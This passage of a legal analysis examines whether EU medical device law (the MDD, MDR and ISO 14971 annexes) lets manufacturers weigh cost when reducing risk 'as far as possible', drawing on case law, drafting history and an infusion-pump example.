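Annexes ZA, ZB and ZC are informative, like Annex D.8, and cannot create legal duties. The pump maker's duty comes from the MDD. When CEN writes that manufacturers "may not" apply ALARP with regard to economic considerations, it is giving its view of what the directive already prohibits. If a court ruled that the directive allows manufacturers to consider cost, its ruling would prevail over the annex.

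The annexes still have a legal function. CEN calls them an integral part of the document and explains that Annex ZA sets out which requirements the presumption of conformity covers, under which conditions and to what extent. A pump maker that rejected the second sensor because of its cost could not then rely on ISO 14971 to show that it had reduced the risk far enough.

Following the standard would not have been enough to meet the essential requirements even without the deviations. CEN states that doing so does not by itself achieve full conformity with any of them, because the standard describes a process for managing risk and contains no requirements on design or manufacture. Manufacturers have to apply the essential requirements within that process themselves. The 2007 text allowed this because it already required manufacturers to base their criteria for acceptable risk on regional regulations.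 The pump maker could comply with both the standard and Annex ZA by treating a risk as acceptable only when no technically practicable measure would reduce it further.

In practice, the annexes affected manufacturers through the notified bodies. BSI, a notified body, published guidance titled *EN ISO 14971:2012* for manufacturers selling in Europe. The guidance said that the directives had not changed and that some companies' files might already comply, but it told manufacturers to bring to their next assessment evidence that they had considered the new annexes. A pump manufacturer that thought CEN had misread the directive could argue that in court, but it still needed a notified body's certificate to sell its pump in the meantime.

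## What does the benefit-risk qualifier in the Medical Device Regulation change?

The MDR kept the phrase "as far as possible" and added a definition, which the MDD lacked. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the device's "benefit-risk ratio". They can therefore leave out a safety measure that would take away too much of the device's benefit. The definition does not mention money, so the pump maker cannot use it to justify leaving out a sensor because of its price. The definition is also hard to apply literally, since a true ratio gives strange results, and the MDR covers some cosmetic products that have no medical benefit to weigh.

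### The new Annex I

Five points in Annex I of the MDR, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), determine how far a manufacturer must go:

- **Point 1** requires devices to perform as intended and to be safe and effective. Any risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. They must also be consistent with strong protection of health and safety, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art.
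- **Point 2** contains the definition. Where the annex requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, it means "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio".
- **Point 3** requires a risk management system that covers the device's whole lifecycle. Manufacturers must identify hazards, evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, control those risks, and revise their measures in the light of experience after sale.
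- **Point 4** sets the order of measures. Manufacturers must eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture, then take adequate protection measures where appropriate, and then provide information for safety and, where appropriate, training. They must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk acceptable.
- **Point 8** requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and side-effects. These must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient or user from the device's performance in normal use.

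The companion regulation on in vitro diagnostics (IVDR) contains the same definition in its own Annex I.

Point 4 resembles the MDD's three steps but differs in two ways. First, it uses the vocabulary of ISO 14971 in requiring manufacturers to judge residual risks acceptable. They must still reduce risks as far as possible through design, so they cannot stop at a threshold of their own. Second, it lists information for safety as a measure separate from the duty to tell users about residual risks. CEN's argument in deviation 7, that information cannot count as risk reduction, is therefore much weaker under the MDR.

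The word "minimise" in point 8 is hard to interpret because point 2 does not define it. If it meant something stricter than "as far as possible", point 8 would require measures that point 2 excuses manufacturers from taking. The legislators are unlikely to have intended that. Earlier directives used the two expressions almost interchangeably, and it is sensible to read them as having the same limit here.

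### Who added the definition?

The European Commission (2012) proposed the MDR on 26 September 2012, about two months after CEN published its content deviations. The proposal used "as far as possible" without defining it. It was stricter than the MDD and the final MDR in one respect, because it required manufacturers to reduce the remaining risks "as far as possible" through protection measures. Under that wording, the pump maker could not have argued that one air sensor was "adequate".

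The European Parliament (2013) adopted many amendments that October but sent the proposal back to committee without closing its first reading. The earliest known version of the definition, dated 11 June 2015, is point 1aa of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which Latvia prepared while it chaired the Council. The number suggests a late insertion, since an earlier draft already had a point 1a. The Council published no reason with the definition and did not name the government that had asked for it. Ministers agreed their position on the articles and annexes on 19 June and left the recitals for later.

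In footnotes to that earlier draft, from February 2015, the Council of the European Union recorded two other proposals for softening the duty. The Netherlands had suggested "as low as reasonably practicable" for the requirement on substances that leak out of a device. For the paragraph on use error, the United Kingdom asked for consistent terms, and the Presidency proposed "as far as possible and appropriate".

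The Netherlands suggested the ALARP formula during the negotiations, but the June text did not adopt it. This is limited evidence that the legislators did not want manufacturers to weigh costs, because the suggestion concerned a single requirement and the reason it failed is unknown.

The definition may have been a reaction to the 2012 annexes. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) recount in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* that the notified bodies' group complained that it was unclear where a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. A definition would have been a natural response, and the timing fits, but no known document confirms the connection.

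### The state of the art in medicine

According to recital 13 of the IVDR, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), manufacturers should fulfil the requirement to reduce risks as far as possible taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art in the field of medicine". Two years earlier, in the Council, France and Austria had wanted to add the state of the art in medicine to the paragraph that became point 8 of the MDR.

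The nearest equivalent in the MDR is in the annex, which refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art for weighing risks against benefits (point 1) and for choosing risk control measures (point 4). Neither point adds "in the field of medicine". The MDR's version still carries more legal weight, because the annex is binding and a recital only guides interpretation.

What counts as "possible" depends on the state of the art, meaning what the field already accepts. If a laboratory had built a prototype sensor that never missed a bubble, the pump maker would not have to use it until the technology was established. If most infusion pumps already had two sensors, a company selling a pump with only one would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible. The words "in the field of medicine" may also widen the comparison from similar products to other ways of treating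 or diagnosing the same patient.

### What the definition excuses

An electrosurgical unit cuts tissue and seals blood vessels with high-frequency electric current, which can burn the patient. The manufacturer could lower the risk of burns by reducing the maximum power, even to the point where the unit no longer cuts. An unqualified duty to reduce risk as far as possible might seem to require this if taken literally. The committee behind ISO 14971 used the same example in 2007 to illustrate a measure of doubtful technical practicability.

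Under the MDR the manufacturer can refuse because the benefit would disappear while some risk remained. The manufacturer hardly needs the definition in this extreme case, since point 1 already requires the unit to perform as intended. The definition matters more when a measure removes only part of the benefit. For example, at a moderately lower power the unit might still cut thin tissue but not thick tissue, so surgeons could use it for fewer operations.

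A measure can also worsen the benefit-risk balance by creating new risks. If a pump's second sensor raised false alarms, nurses might begin to ignore the pump and miss other emergencies. The company would have to compare the risk from air in the line with the risk from missed alarms, and could leave the sensor out if it made the pump more dangerous overall.

In either case, the manufacturer does not compare the measure's price with the harm it prevents. The definition therefore limits the manufacturer's duty on grounds of benefit. Manufacturers could already raise such objections under deviation 3 by calling them technical, but the MDR gives them a basis in the law itself.

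### Is the "ratio" a real ratio?

Suppose the electrosurgical unit at full power has a benefit of 100 and a risk of 10, on some common scale, and that the lower power setting reduces the benefit to 60 and the risk to 5. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Setting | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk | Benefit − risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Lower power | 60 | 5 | 12 | 55 |

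The lower setting raises the ratio from 10 to 12, so on a literal reading it does not adversely affect the ratio, and the manufacturer must reduce the power. Patients would then lose 40 units of benefit to avoid 5 units of risk. Net benefit would fall from 90 to 55, so under a test based on net benefit the manufacturer would not have to make the reduction.

The two tests differ in how much benefit a measure must destroy before the manufacturer may leave it out:

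- **Net-benefit test:** benefit lost > risk removed
- **Ratio test:** benefit lost > (original benefit ÷ original risk) × risk removed

In the example, the measure removes 5 units of risk. The manufacturer may omit it under the net-benefit test if it would reduce the benefit by more than 5 units, but under the ratio test only if it would reduce the benefit by more than 50.

The original ratio therefore works much like the disproportion factor in ALARP, with lost benefit in place of cost. But the multiplier moves in the wrong direction for the ratio test to be defended as a precaution in favour of safety. British regulators demand a larger factor where the risk is higher, whereas under the ratio test the multiplier grows as the device gets safer. If the unit's original risk were 1 instead of 10, the multiplier would be 100, and the manufacturer might have to give up almost half of the benefit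 to halve a risk that was already small. The ratio could also be excellent for a unit with very little benefit, provided that it almost never burned anyone.

The ratio test has one practical advantage because it needs no common scale for risk and benefit. The manufacturer only has to know that the lower setting removes 50% of the risk and 40% of the benefit, whereas the net-benefit test requires it to compare burns with successful operations directly. However, manufacturers have to make that comparison anyway, because points 1 and 8 require them to weigh risks against benefits.

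The MDR does not define "benefit-risk ratio", but Article 2(24) defines "benefit-risk determination" as the analysis of all assessments of benefit and risk that may be relevant to using the device for its intended purpose. This describes a judgement on all the evidence and includes no formula. Article 2(23) defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, without saying how to combine them. The MDR therefore seems unlikely to require manufacturers to calculate a literal ratio, since it does not say how to measure benefit or risk.

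The drafting history weakly supports the same reading. The Council's June 2015 text used both "risk benefit ratio" and "benefit-risk ratio", which are mathematically reciprocals, so the drafters seem to have used "ratio" loosely to mean the balance between benefit and risk. No known official guidance or court ruling settles the point, but the net-benefit test fits the regulation better and avoids requiring measures that leave patients worse off.

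### Products with no medical purpose

Neither test works well for the products listed in Annex XVI of the MDR, which have no medical purpose. They include non-corrective coloured contact lenses, fillers injected to smooth the skin, liposuction equipment, lasers for removing hair or tattoos, and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull. The European Commission describes them as similar to medical devices in function and risk profile, but a healthy person who has a tattoo removed gains no clinical benefit to offset the risk of a burn.

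Point 9 of Annex I addresses part of this problem. For Annex XVI products, it replaces the weighing of risk against benefit in points 1 and 8 with a limit on risk. The product must present no risk at all, or no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. The Commission's 2012 proposal had allowed only the "minimum acceptable risks", and the Council changed "minimum" to "maximum" in June 2015. A few months earlier, the delegations had not agreed on which safety test to apply, and Denmark and Germany had opposed covering aesthetic products.

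Point 9 does not change point 2, so the duty to reduce risk as far as possible still depends on a benefit-risk ratio. If only medical benefits count, a tattoo laser has no benefit and its ratio is zero. No safety measure could make that ratio worse, so the definition in point 2 would never limit the duty. The manufacturer would have to keep reducing the laser's power until any further reduction would breach the separate requirement in point 1 that the product perform as intended.

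The MDR applies to Annex XVI products only through common specifications, which are detailed binding rules that the Commission adopts. The original deadline for them was 26 May 2020. The Commission adopted them on 1 December 2022, and they have applied since 22 June 2023. A manufacturer who follows them gains a presumption of conformity with points 2 to 5, 8 and 9 of Annex I and with the safety requirement in point 1.

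The specifications in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022) require the manufacturer to confirm that it has eliminated or reduced risks as far as possible and that the overall residual risk is acceptable. The Commission's draft also replaced the limit in point 2, requiring management to adopt the principle of reducing risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the overall residual risk". Under that wording, the maker of a tattoo laser could leave out a cooling system that caused more injuries than it prevented, but not one that merely made treatment take more sessions, unless it stopped the laser from performing as intended. This duty is stricter than the one for medical devices, which seems right for a product that exposes healthy people to risk.

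Another passage in the specifications is more lenient. Manufacturers must work through safe design, safe manufacture, protective measures and information in that order, moving to the next only if the previous one is impossible or has not made the risk acceptable. A manufacturer whose design already achieves an acceptable risk would apparently stop there, whereas in 2012 CEN read the MDD as requiring every type of measure that improves safety. The passage is hard to reconcile with the requirement to reduce risks as far as possible. It most likely means that manufacturers must do everything possible with each type of measure before turning to the next.

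Some products have both a medical and a cosmetic purpose, such as a filler for repairing scars and smoothing wrinkles. Article 1(3) of the MDR requires them to meet the rules for both purposes. The manufacturer therefore cannot use the benefit to patients with scars to justify a risk to customers with wrinkles.

### Whose benefits count, and can price be one?

Point 1 refers only to benefits "to the patient", while point 8 refers to benefits to "the patient and/or user". The Council added users to point 8 between February and June 2015. The MDR defines a user as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, so if a needle guard protects nurses from injury, the manufacturer can include that benefit under point 8. Point 2 does not specify whose benefits belong in the ratio, but it would make little sense to exclude a benefit that counts in point 8.

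The manufacturer's profits do not count in a benefit-risk determination, which assesses the use of the device for its intended purpose. Profits have no bearing on that use and are not a benefit to the patient or the user. The pump maker therefore cannot include the second sensor's £400,000 cost in the determination. The same reasoning probably excludes a hospital's savings from buying a cheaper pump.

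Reduced availability is a harder case. Suppose the extra sensor raises the price so much that a tenth of patients no longer get a pump. Across all patients, the benefit might fall from 100 to 90. The risk might fall from 10 to 9 because fewer people use the pump, and from 9 to 8 because the sensor works. The net benefit then falls from 90 to 82, which would excuse the company from adding the sensor, but the ratio of benefit to risk rises from 10 to 11.25, which would not. Losing average patients never changes a literal ratio, because it removes benefit and risk in equal proportion.

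The company would first have to show that patients who go without the pump belong in the calculation. Most of the wording is against it. Point 8 counts benefits "arising from the achieved performance of the device", and a patient who never receives a pump gains nothing from its performance and runs no risk from it. However, the MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes a positive impact on public health, and a pump that few hospitals can afford would not have one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also associate the definition in point 2 with the "opportunity costs" of risk management, a term broad enough to include lost treatment. Because the Commission's draft of the AI Act had no such definition, they infer that it excluded those costs.

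The pump maker can therefore argue from availability, but the argument is weak. The maker would need evidence that identifiable groups of patients would lose treatment because of the sensor and have no comparable alternative. The argument would fail if another company sold a two-sensor pump that small hospitals could afford.

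## Does "as far as possible" really exclude cost?

Under the MDR, a manufacturer probably cannot leave out a safety measure just because of its cost to the company. Under the MDD, which remained in force until May 2021, this was much more doubtful, because a recital linked every duty to reduce risk to "economical considerations". Neither side in the dispute cites a court ruling on the phrase itself. The closest case, *Commission v United Kingdom*, concerned employers, and the judges decided it without settling whether cost counts.

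### The case for exclusion

The pump maker's second air sensor exists and works, so fitting it is possible whatever it costs. In *Edwards*, the mine owner could weigh money against risk because the duty was to do what was "reasonably practicable", not what was "physically possible". The general duty in device law uses "possible" without "reasonably", which suggests that a manufacturer cannot weigh money against risk.

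That contrast comes from English law, however, and the Council of the European Communities published the MDD in nine languages. An English judge's distinction cannot settle what all nine versions mean. "Possible" can also allow for limits on effort, as when someone promises to reply as soon as possible without promising to stay up all night.

The absence of "reasonably" would matter more if the legislators had considered the word and rejected it. They certainly knew the phrase "reasonably practicable". The Commission pointed out in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (European Court of Justice, 2007) that some early worker safety directives had used it and later ones had abandoned it. But no known record shows that the legislators considered it for the MDD.

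According to CEN's record in deviation 3, the Commission thought the directives excluded economic considerations. Manufacturers have practical reasons to take this view seriously, since the Commission decides which standards carry a presumption of conformity, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The best argument that "as far as possible" excludes cost applies only to the MDR and the IVDR. Their definition of the phrase includes only one limit, the benefit-risk ratio. If the legislators had wanted cost to be a second limit, the definition would have been the obvious place to include it.

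### The MDD's recitals on economic considerations

The case against exclusion rests mainly on one MDD recital, which covers any reference to "minimizing" or "reducing" risk in the annexes. Manufacturers and authorities must read these references in light of the technology and practice available to the designer, and of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The next recital repeats most of this for the essential requirements in general and adds that they should be applied "with discretion".

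The Council of the European Communities included both recitals in the original 1993 text, so they were not a later concession to industry. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group stresses that they date from 1993 when it argues that deviation 3 is inconsistent with the directive's objective. The 1998 directive on in vitro diagnostics had a similar recital. In BONEZONE, Packard and Vollebregt conclude that nobody can originally have intended to exclude all economic considerations.

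They also report that the active implants directive does not mention economic considerations. Read separately, the directives might therefore let the maker of an infusion pump consider cost but not the maker of a pacemaker. The legislators probably did not want this, because according to another of its recitals, the MDD is based largely on the implants directive "in the interest of uniform Community rules".

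Cost has a limited role even under the MDD's recital, which allows economic considerations only if they are compatible with a high level of protection. Suppose a pump with one sensor caused one death per thousand years of use. Ten thousand pumps running for ten years would then cause about 100 deaths. The company could hardly claim to offer a high level of protection, so the price of a second sensor would be irrelevant. If the rate were one death per ten million years, the claim would be plausible, and the company could then argue that £400,000 was too much to spend on reducing the risk further.

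Under ALARP, British law lets a company weigh cost at every level of risk, but the company may omit a safety measure because of cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The recital instead requires a company to reach a high level of protection first, and it doesn't specify how much weight cost carries after that.

### The weight of a recital

The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group correctly argues that recitals are part of the legal text, citing the EU institutions' drafting guide and the Court's ruling in Case C-219/11. But recitals are not binding. Under the Court's settled case law, a recital can help a judge choose between possible meanings of a provision, but it cannot justify departing from the provision or reading it in a way that clearly contradicts its wording.

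In section 2 of the MDD's Annex I, "possible" is better read as "possible in the circumstances", with cost included among the circumstances because of the recital. The recital is expressly about how to read "reducing", the verb that section 2 uses. If "possible" could only mean "technically possible", the recital would conflict with section 2, and section 2 would prevail. The recital's reference to economic considerations would then have almost no effect on the main duty to reduce risk.

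The Commission's use of recitals is also hard to defend as consistent. In its case against Britain, it relied on a recital to argue that employers may not weigh cost. For devices, it rejected all the arguments about economic considerations from manufacturers and notified bodies, even though the MDD's recital supported them. It may have had a good answer, but no record of one has emerged.

The recital left some room for economic considerations, at least for small risks in devices that were already very safe. CEN therefore overstated the position in 2012 when it wrote that the MDD left none.

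### The recital's disappearance

The MDR has no equivalent recital. Recital 13 of the IVDR is a replacement of sorts, but it refers only to the state of the art in medicine and omits economic considerations. Recital 2 of the MDR mentions the sector's small and medium-sized enterprises, but only in describing the regulation's general aims, not in connection with reducing risk.

The legislators may have dropped the recital to exclude cost, because they thought the new definition made it unnecessary, or because they were writing a new preamble. No explanation is known. Dropping a permission to consider cost also doesn't amount to forbidding it.

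The timing suggests that the omission was deliberate. The notified bodies published their paper in October 2014, while the Council was still negotiating the MDR, and quoted the recital in full as their main legal argument. The Council then added a definition that mentions benefit but not cost. Whatever the reason, a pump maker selling under the MDR can no longer rely on the only passage that expressly supported it.

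### *Commission v United Kingdom*

The Court of Justice came closest to the question in a dispute about the 1989 framework directive on worker safety. Article 5(1) requires employers to keep workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Article 5(4) lets member states relax the employer's responsibility for events that are roughly force majeure, such as unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control. The British Act of 1974 imposes the duty only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Commission complained about this qualification in 1997 and took Britain to court over it in 2005.

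The Commission argued that employers had to remain responsible for any harm to workers' health and safety, except in cases of force majeure. It also argued that the British test conflicted with a recital stating that worker safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations", because the test took account of the cost of preventive measures.

Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and that each member state could decide how to make employers liable. It said the defence its law gave employers was narrow, because an employer had to show that the burden of further precautions was grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the courts ignored the employer's finances.

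In *Health & Safety*, a note written before the judgment, the law firm CMS warned that a British defeat might make gross disproportion irrelevant and force companies to reconsider their use of ALARP in safety cases, the documents that justify operating a hazardous site.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case on 14 June 2007. It first held that Article 5(1) states a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability. It also found that nothing in the rest of Article 5 obliged member states to hold employers liable without fault.

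The Court then considered whether the British phrase reduced the duty itself. The Commission called the duty absolute, but weakened its case by conceding that employers need not provide a workplace with zero risk and might find some risks too small to need any preventive measures. It therefore had to explain what the duty did require and how British law fell short. The Court found that it had not done so, and the Commission lost because it bears the burden of proof in such proceedings.

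The Court did not endorse weighing cost against safety in its findings. It decided only that the Commission had failed to prove a breach. *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007), a news item from ETUI-REHS, the European trade unions' research institute, went further than the judgment when it claimed that the ruling allowed financial considerations to limit the employer's duty.

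### The Advocate General's opinion on cost

Before the judgment, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi gave the Court his opinion. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives the judges non-binding advice on how to decide a case. Mengozzi recommended dismissing the case but rejected the British approach to cost.

The barrister McDonald (2007) quotes the key passages in *Being reasonable*. For Mengozzi, the test was "whether it is, objectively speaking, technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". The British test also balanced the costs of prevention against the harm, even for risks that an employer could eliminate. Britain had argued that this balance would rarely favour the employer. Mengozzi replied that such balancing was impermissible anyway, because the European system appeared to put the individual worker before the enterprise.

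He still advised dismissal, despite this view, because of how the Commission had argued its case. According to ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, a critique of the opinion, he considered the Commission to have produced no evidence on this point. If the Court decided to examine it anyway, he thought it would have to find the British clause incompatible with the directive. McDonald called the opinion highly persuasive and expected the Court to accept its reasoning if the Commission brought a better case.

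The judges neither adopted nor rejected that reasoning. It remains the clearest statement by a member of the Court that a European safety duty excludes cost, but it is only an opinion and concerns different legislation.

### From employers to manufacturers

One part of the judgment weakens the argument from the missing word "reasonably". Britain and Ireland had asked for "reasonably practicable" in the 1989 directive, and the other governments refused. The Commission inferred from this that employers must be liable without fault. The European Court of Justice disagreed, because the minutes of the Council meeting showed that the phrase had come up because common-law courts have to interpret statutes literally, so an absolute duty would have caused problems there that it would not cause elsewhere.

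If European drafters expected continental courts to apply absolute wording with some flexibility, they could have expected the same for "as far as possible". The minutes of a 1988 working party, cited by ETUI-REHS, are evidence against this. They record the Belgian delegation insisting that taking costs and benefits into account was unacceptable, so at least one government objected on substance. Still, if the Court would not infer much from an express rejection, it should infer even less from the silence of the MDD's drafters.

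Mengozzi's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, and it applies better to the MDR than to the MDD. He gave priority to the individual over the enterprise, and a recital in the 1989 directive supports him. The same reasoning would have been awkward under the MDD, whose recital favoured economic considerations. The MDR has neither recital, so a court is free to start from the purpose of protecting patients. The comparison is still imperfect because a patient may need the pump to survive, whereas a worker gains no health benefit from a dangerous roadway. This is a reason to be more careful about measures that make pumps scarce.

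The procedure would also differ. The Commission sued Britain because a national statute had added words to a directive. The MDR is a regulation, which applies directly, so the meaning of "as far as possible" would more naturally come up when a manufacturer challenged the refusal of a certificate or an order to withdraw its product. A national court could then refer the question to the Court of Justice. *The Oracle has spoken*, by the Scottish advocate Stewart (2007), suggested that the Commission would have done better to wait for a concrete case of that kind in worker safety.

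No known reference to the Court of Justice concerns the meaning of "as far as possible" in device law. The Court has interpreted the Medical Devices Directive on other matters, such as a ban on exporting dental amalgam containing mercury in a 2009 case. Manufacturers may have had little incentive to litigate, because a challenge takes years and a company that needs its certificate can often add the safety measure or justify omitting it on grounds other than cost.

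The wording also matters more for devices than for workplaces because a notified body assesses the pump before anyone can buy it, while inspectors see only some workplaces, often after an accident. An official of the British inspectors' union told ETUI-REHS that "reasonably practicable" had never limited its members' ability to act against employers, and that the real obstacle was a shortage of inspectors.

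### Proportionality

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires a measure to be suitable for its aim and to go no further than the aim requires. Courts try to interpret legislation consistently with it, so a manufacturer could argue that a duty to reduce risk at any price breaches the principle. The second sensor would cost £400,000 to prevent 0.01 expected deaths, or £40 million per death prevented. If each sensor cost £4,000, the figure would be £4 billion, and a court might well refuse to believe that the legislators intended that result.

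Britain made a version of this argument in its defence against the Commission, saying that the content of the employer's duty came from Articles 6 to 12 of the directive and from the principle of proportionality. The European Court of Justice agreed about Articles 6 to 12 and added the more specific directives on particular industries, but did not mention proportionality in its findings. Because the Commission had already failed to prove its case, the Court did not need to address proportionality, so the omission is little evidence of whether it accepted that part of the argument.

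The argument has two weaknesses under the MDR. The legislators have already limited the duty through the benefit-risk ratio and the state of the art, and a court could decide that these limits make it proportionate. EU courts also give great weight to public health, so a company would have to show more than that the measure was poor value for money.

Proportionality is therefore most useful as a safeguard against absurd results. It might excuse a manufacturer from spending billions to prevent one death. It is unlikely to let the pump maker routinely compare costs and benefits with a factor of 2 or 10, as British practice does.

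### Profit, access and the state of the art

Much of the disagreement comes from using "cost" to mean different things. A safety measure can reduce the manufacturer's profit, raise the price so much that patients lose access to treatment, or be so expensive that the industry has never adopted it and the state of the art does not include it.

**Profit** is the easiest consideration to exclude. The MDR's definition does not allow for it, and even critics of deviation 3 do not openly defend it. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group accepts that economic considerations will always play some part in decisions, but concludes that manufacturers must not trade safety off against "business perspectives". A company with a very safe pump could have made a respectable argument under the MDD's recital that £400,000 was too much, but it should expect that argument to fail under the MDR unless the cost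 is so extreme that proportionality applies.

**Access** has a better claim to count, because patients are the ones who lose it. The same group warns that reducing risk without limit could make devices unaffordable for many patients. The MDD addresses this in another recital, which distinguishes the safety rules from the measures that member states take to fund public health and sickness insurance. On that view, if a safer pump costs more, governments and insurers should decide whether to pay for it, and the manufacturer should not sell a less safe pump to keep the price down. But governments and insurers do not always fund the safer pump, and patients who go without a pump can die. Under the MDR, a manufacturer can still argue that lost treatment is a lost benefit, though that argument is weak.

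Cost enters most easily, and probably lawfully, through the state of the art, because a field rarely accepts measures that hardly anyone can afford. In BONEZONE, Packard and Vollebregt give the example of the IEC 60601 standards for electrical medical equipment, which accept a device that stays safe after a single fault. An engineer could often protect against two faults at once, so if "as far as possible" meant the technical maximum, devices that met these standards would not be safe enough, and the standards could not have been harmonised with the directives.

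The example shows that European law accepts less than the technical maximum. It does not prove that cost is the reason, because extra components also add ways to fail. But people who write standards know what equipment costs, and price probably influenced how much they required.

The pump maker can use this only indirectly. If the relevant standard requires only one air sensor and most competing pumps have only one, the company can argue that one sensor is the state of the art without mentioning the £400,000. That argument weakens as competitors start fitting a second sensor, even if the sensor's price and the risk stay the same.

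## How do manufacturers decide when they have done enough?

A duty to reduce risk as far as possible needs a stopping point, because engineers can nearly always think of one more safety measure. Under the MDR's definition, manufacturers may stop where a further measure would worsen the benefit-risk ratio. Under the guidance they follow, manufacturers can usually stop earlier, once the device meets the relevant technical standards or matches accepted practice. Cost is not officially a factor in that decision, but it can influence what the standards require.

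### The 2014 consensus paper

Version 1.1 of the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's consensus paper is dated 13 October 2014, two years after CEN published the seven content deviations. Six of the working group's eighteen members worked for notified bodies, including BSI, TÜV Süd and TÜV Rheinland. The other twelve came from manufacturers such as Philips, Siemens and Roche, or from trade associations. One of these twelve, van Vroonhoven, later became convener of the international working group on ISO 14971. The paper was therefore an agreement between assessors and some of the companies they assess. According to a note on its cover, the Commission had not accepted it.

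The group assumed that "risk" in the directives means what ISO 14971 calls "unacceptable risk". If so, manufacturers have to reduce only their unacceptable risks as far as possible, and CEN's first two deviations largely disappear. The group justified this by pointing out that the directives use "risk" loosely, which is true but doesn't show that they ever use it to mean "unacceptable risk". Section 1 of the MDD's Annex I required any risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits, which would make little sense if "risks" already meant unacceptable ones.

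The group then set out a procedure. The manufacturer first considers whether death or a serious deterioration in health is unlikely, both in normal operation and as a result of malfunctions or poor instructions. If it is unlikely, the risk is acceptable and the manufacturer can stop. The group modelled this test on the MDD's criteria for taking action on devices already in use, and it did not define "unlikely". If the risk fails the test, the manufacturer must reduce it and may choose an end-point. The group gave four examples:

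- **Harmonised standards:** The manufacturer applies the state-of-the-art measures that a harmonised standard specifies for that category of device. The group preferred this end-point.
- **Other recognised standards or publications:** The manufacturer uses these, national or international, if no harmonised standard exists.
- **The manufacturer's own assessment:** If there are no such publications either, the manufacturer works out the best means of reducing the risk. It records its criteria, which draw on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
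- **No further improvement:** The manufacturer stops when additional measures would not make the device safer.

Only the last of these resembles a literal duty to reduce risk as far as possible. Under the others, a manufacturer may stop reducing risk while an effective measure is still available. A manufacturer that cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level has to show that the medical benefit outweighs the remaining risk.

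The group warned against trading safety for business interests, but the only requirement it set to support that warning was that manufacturers document their end-point criteria. None of the six questions on its checklist for assessors concerns cost. An assessor could see that the pump maker had stopped at the level of an existing standard, but nothing on the checklist would lead the assessor to ask whether the company stopped there because a second air sensor would cost £400,000.

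The group also concluded that the 2012 annexes contained errors and asked the European standards bodies to amend them.

### What changed in ISO 14971:2019

In December 2019, ISO published the third edition of the standard without the old Annex D, where the committee had discussed ALARP. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers to manufacturers' questions, that annex had caused much of the difference between the directives and the 2007 edition. The committee moved much of its guidance to a separate technical report, ISO/TR 24971, which it can revise more easily.

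Some readers concluded that ALARP had been dropped. In *How to Approach Risk Management Under ISO and MDR Updates*, an answer to a reader's question in BONEZONE, Anastassova (2020) wrote that the new standard no longer mentions ALARP and that manufacturers may no longer use it. Anastassova was a regulatory affairs manager at StarFish Medical, which advises on device development.

The new edition does mention ALARP. Clause 4.2 requires top management to write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. In a note to that clause, quoted by Bills (2020), in *ISO TR 24971:2020*, the committee lists three approaches that the policy can adopt:

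- reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable;
- reducing risk as low as reasonably achievable;
- reducing risk as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.

The third approach has the same wording as the MDR's definition. Bills, a consultant with more than twenty years on the ISO working group, points out that the note is informative and imposes no requirement.

The basic procedure also survived, as van Vroonhoven explains: a manufacturer still has to add control measures only if a risk fails its own criteria. The larger change is that a manufacturer must now weigh the device's overall residual risk against the benefits in every case, not only when that risk fails its criteria. This meets half of CEN's fourth deviation, which had also demanded such a weighing for each individual risk.

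### ALARP and "as far as possible" as alternative policies

In June 2020, ISO published the revised guidance, ISO/TR 24971:2020, which combined the 2013 guidance with some of the annexes removed from the standard (ISO, 2020). Annex C explains how to write a policy on acceptable risk. Bills lists five possible elements: the policy's purpose, its scope, the factors that determine the criteria, the approach to risk control, and the rules for review and approval. For the risk control element, management chooses an approach such as ALARP or "as far as possible". Bills adds that regulation may influence the choice, as it does in the EU.

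The committee thus treats the two phrases as options for different markets. It also kept much of what the Commission had objected to. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote a passage from Annex C that keeps both economic practicability and the 2007 warning about unnecessary risk. The consultancy NAMSA, which compares the standard with the regulation in *Risk Management for MDR*, says that a policy may also leave negligible risks alone, but that the MDR makes no such exception.

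Bills also criticises companies that label the middle region of their probability-severity charts "ALARP", a mistake familiar from British diagrams. In the new guidance, that region is for risks that need further investigation.

Van Vroonhoven uses a similar chart, and on his account a manufacturer could do much the same work under either policy. Where no standard or regulation offers a solution, he lets the manufacturer adopt a policy of reducing risk "as far as possible" and use the chart to set the end-point. The manufacturer would then stop at a threshold it had set itself, which CEN had ruled out in its second deviation. He also explains "reasonably practicable" as "technically feasible in practice", which leaves out the sacrifice that the judges in *Edwards* weighed against the risk.

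### The European amendment of 2021

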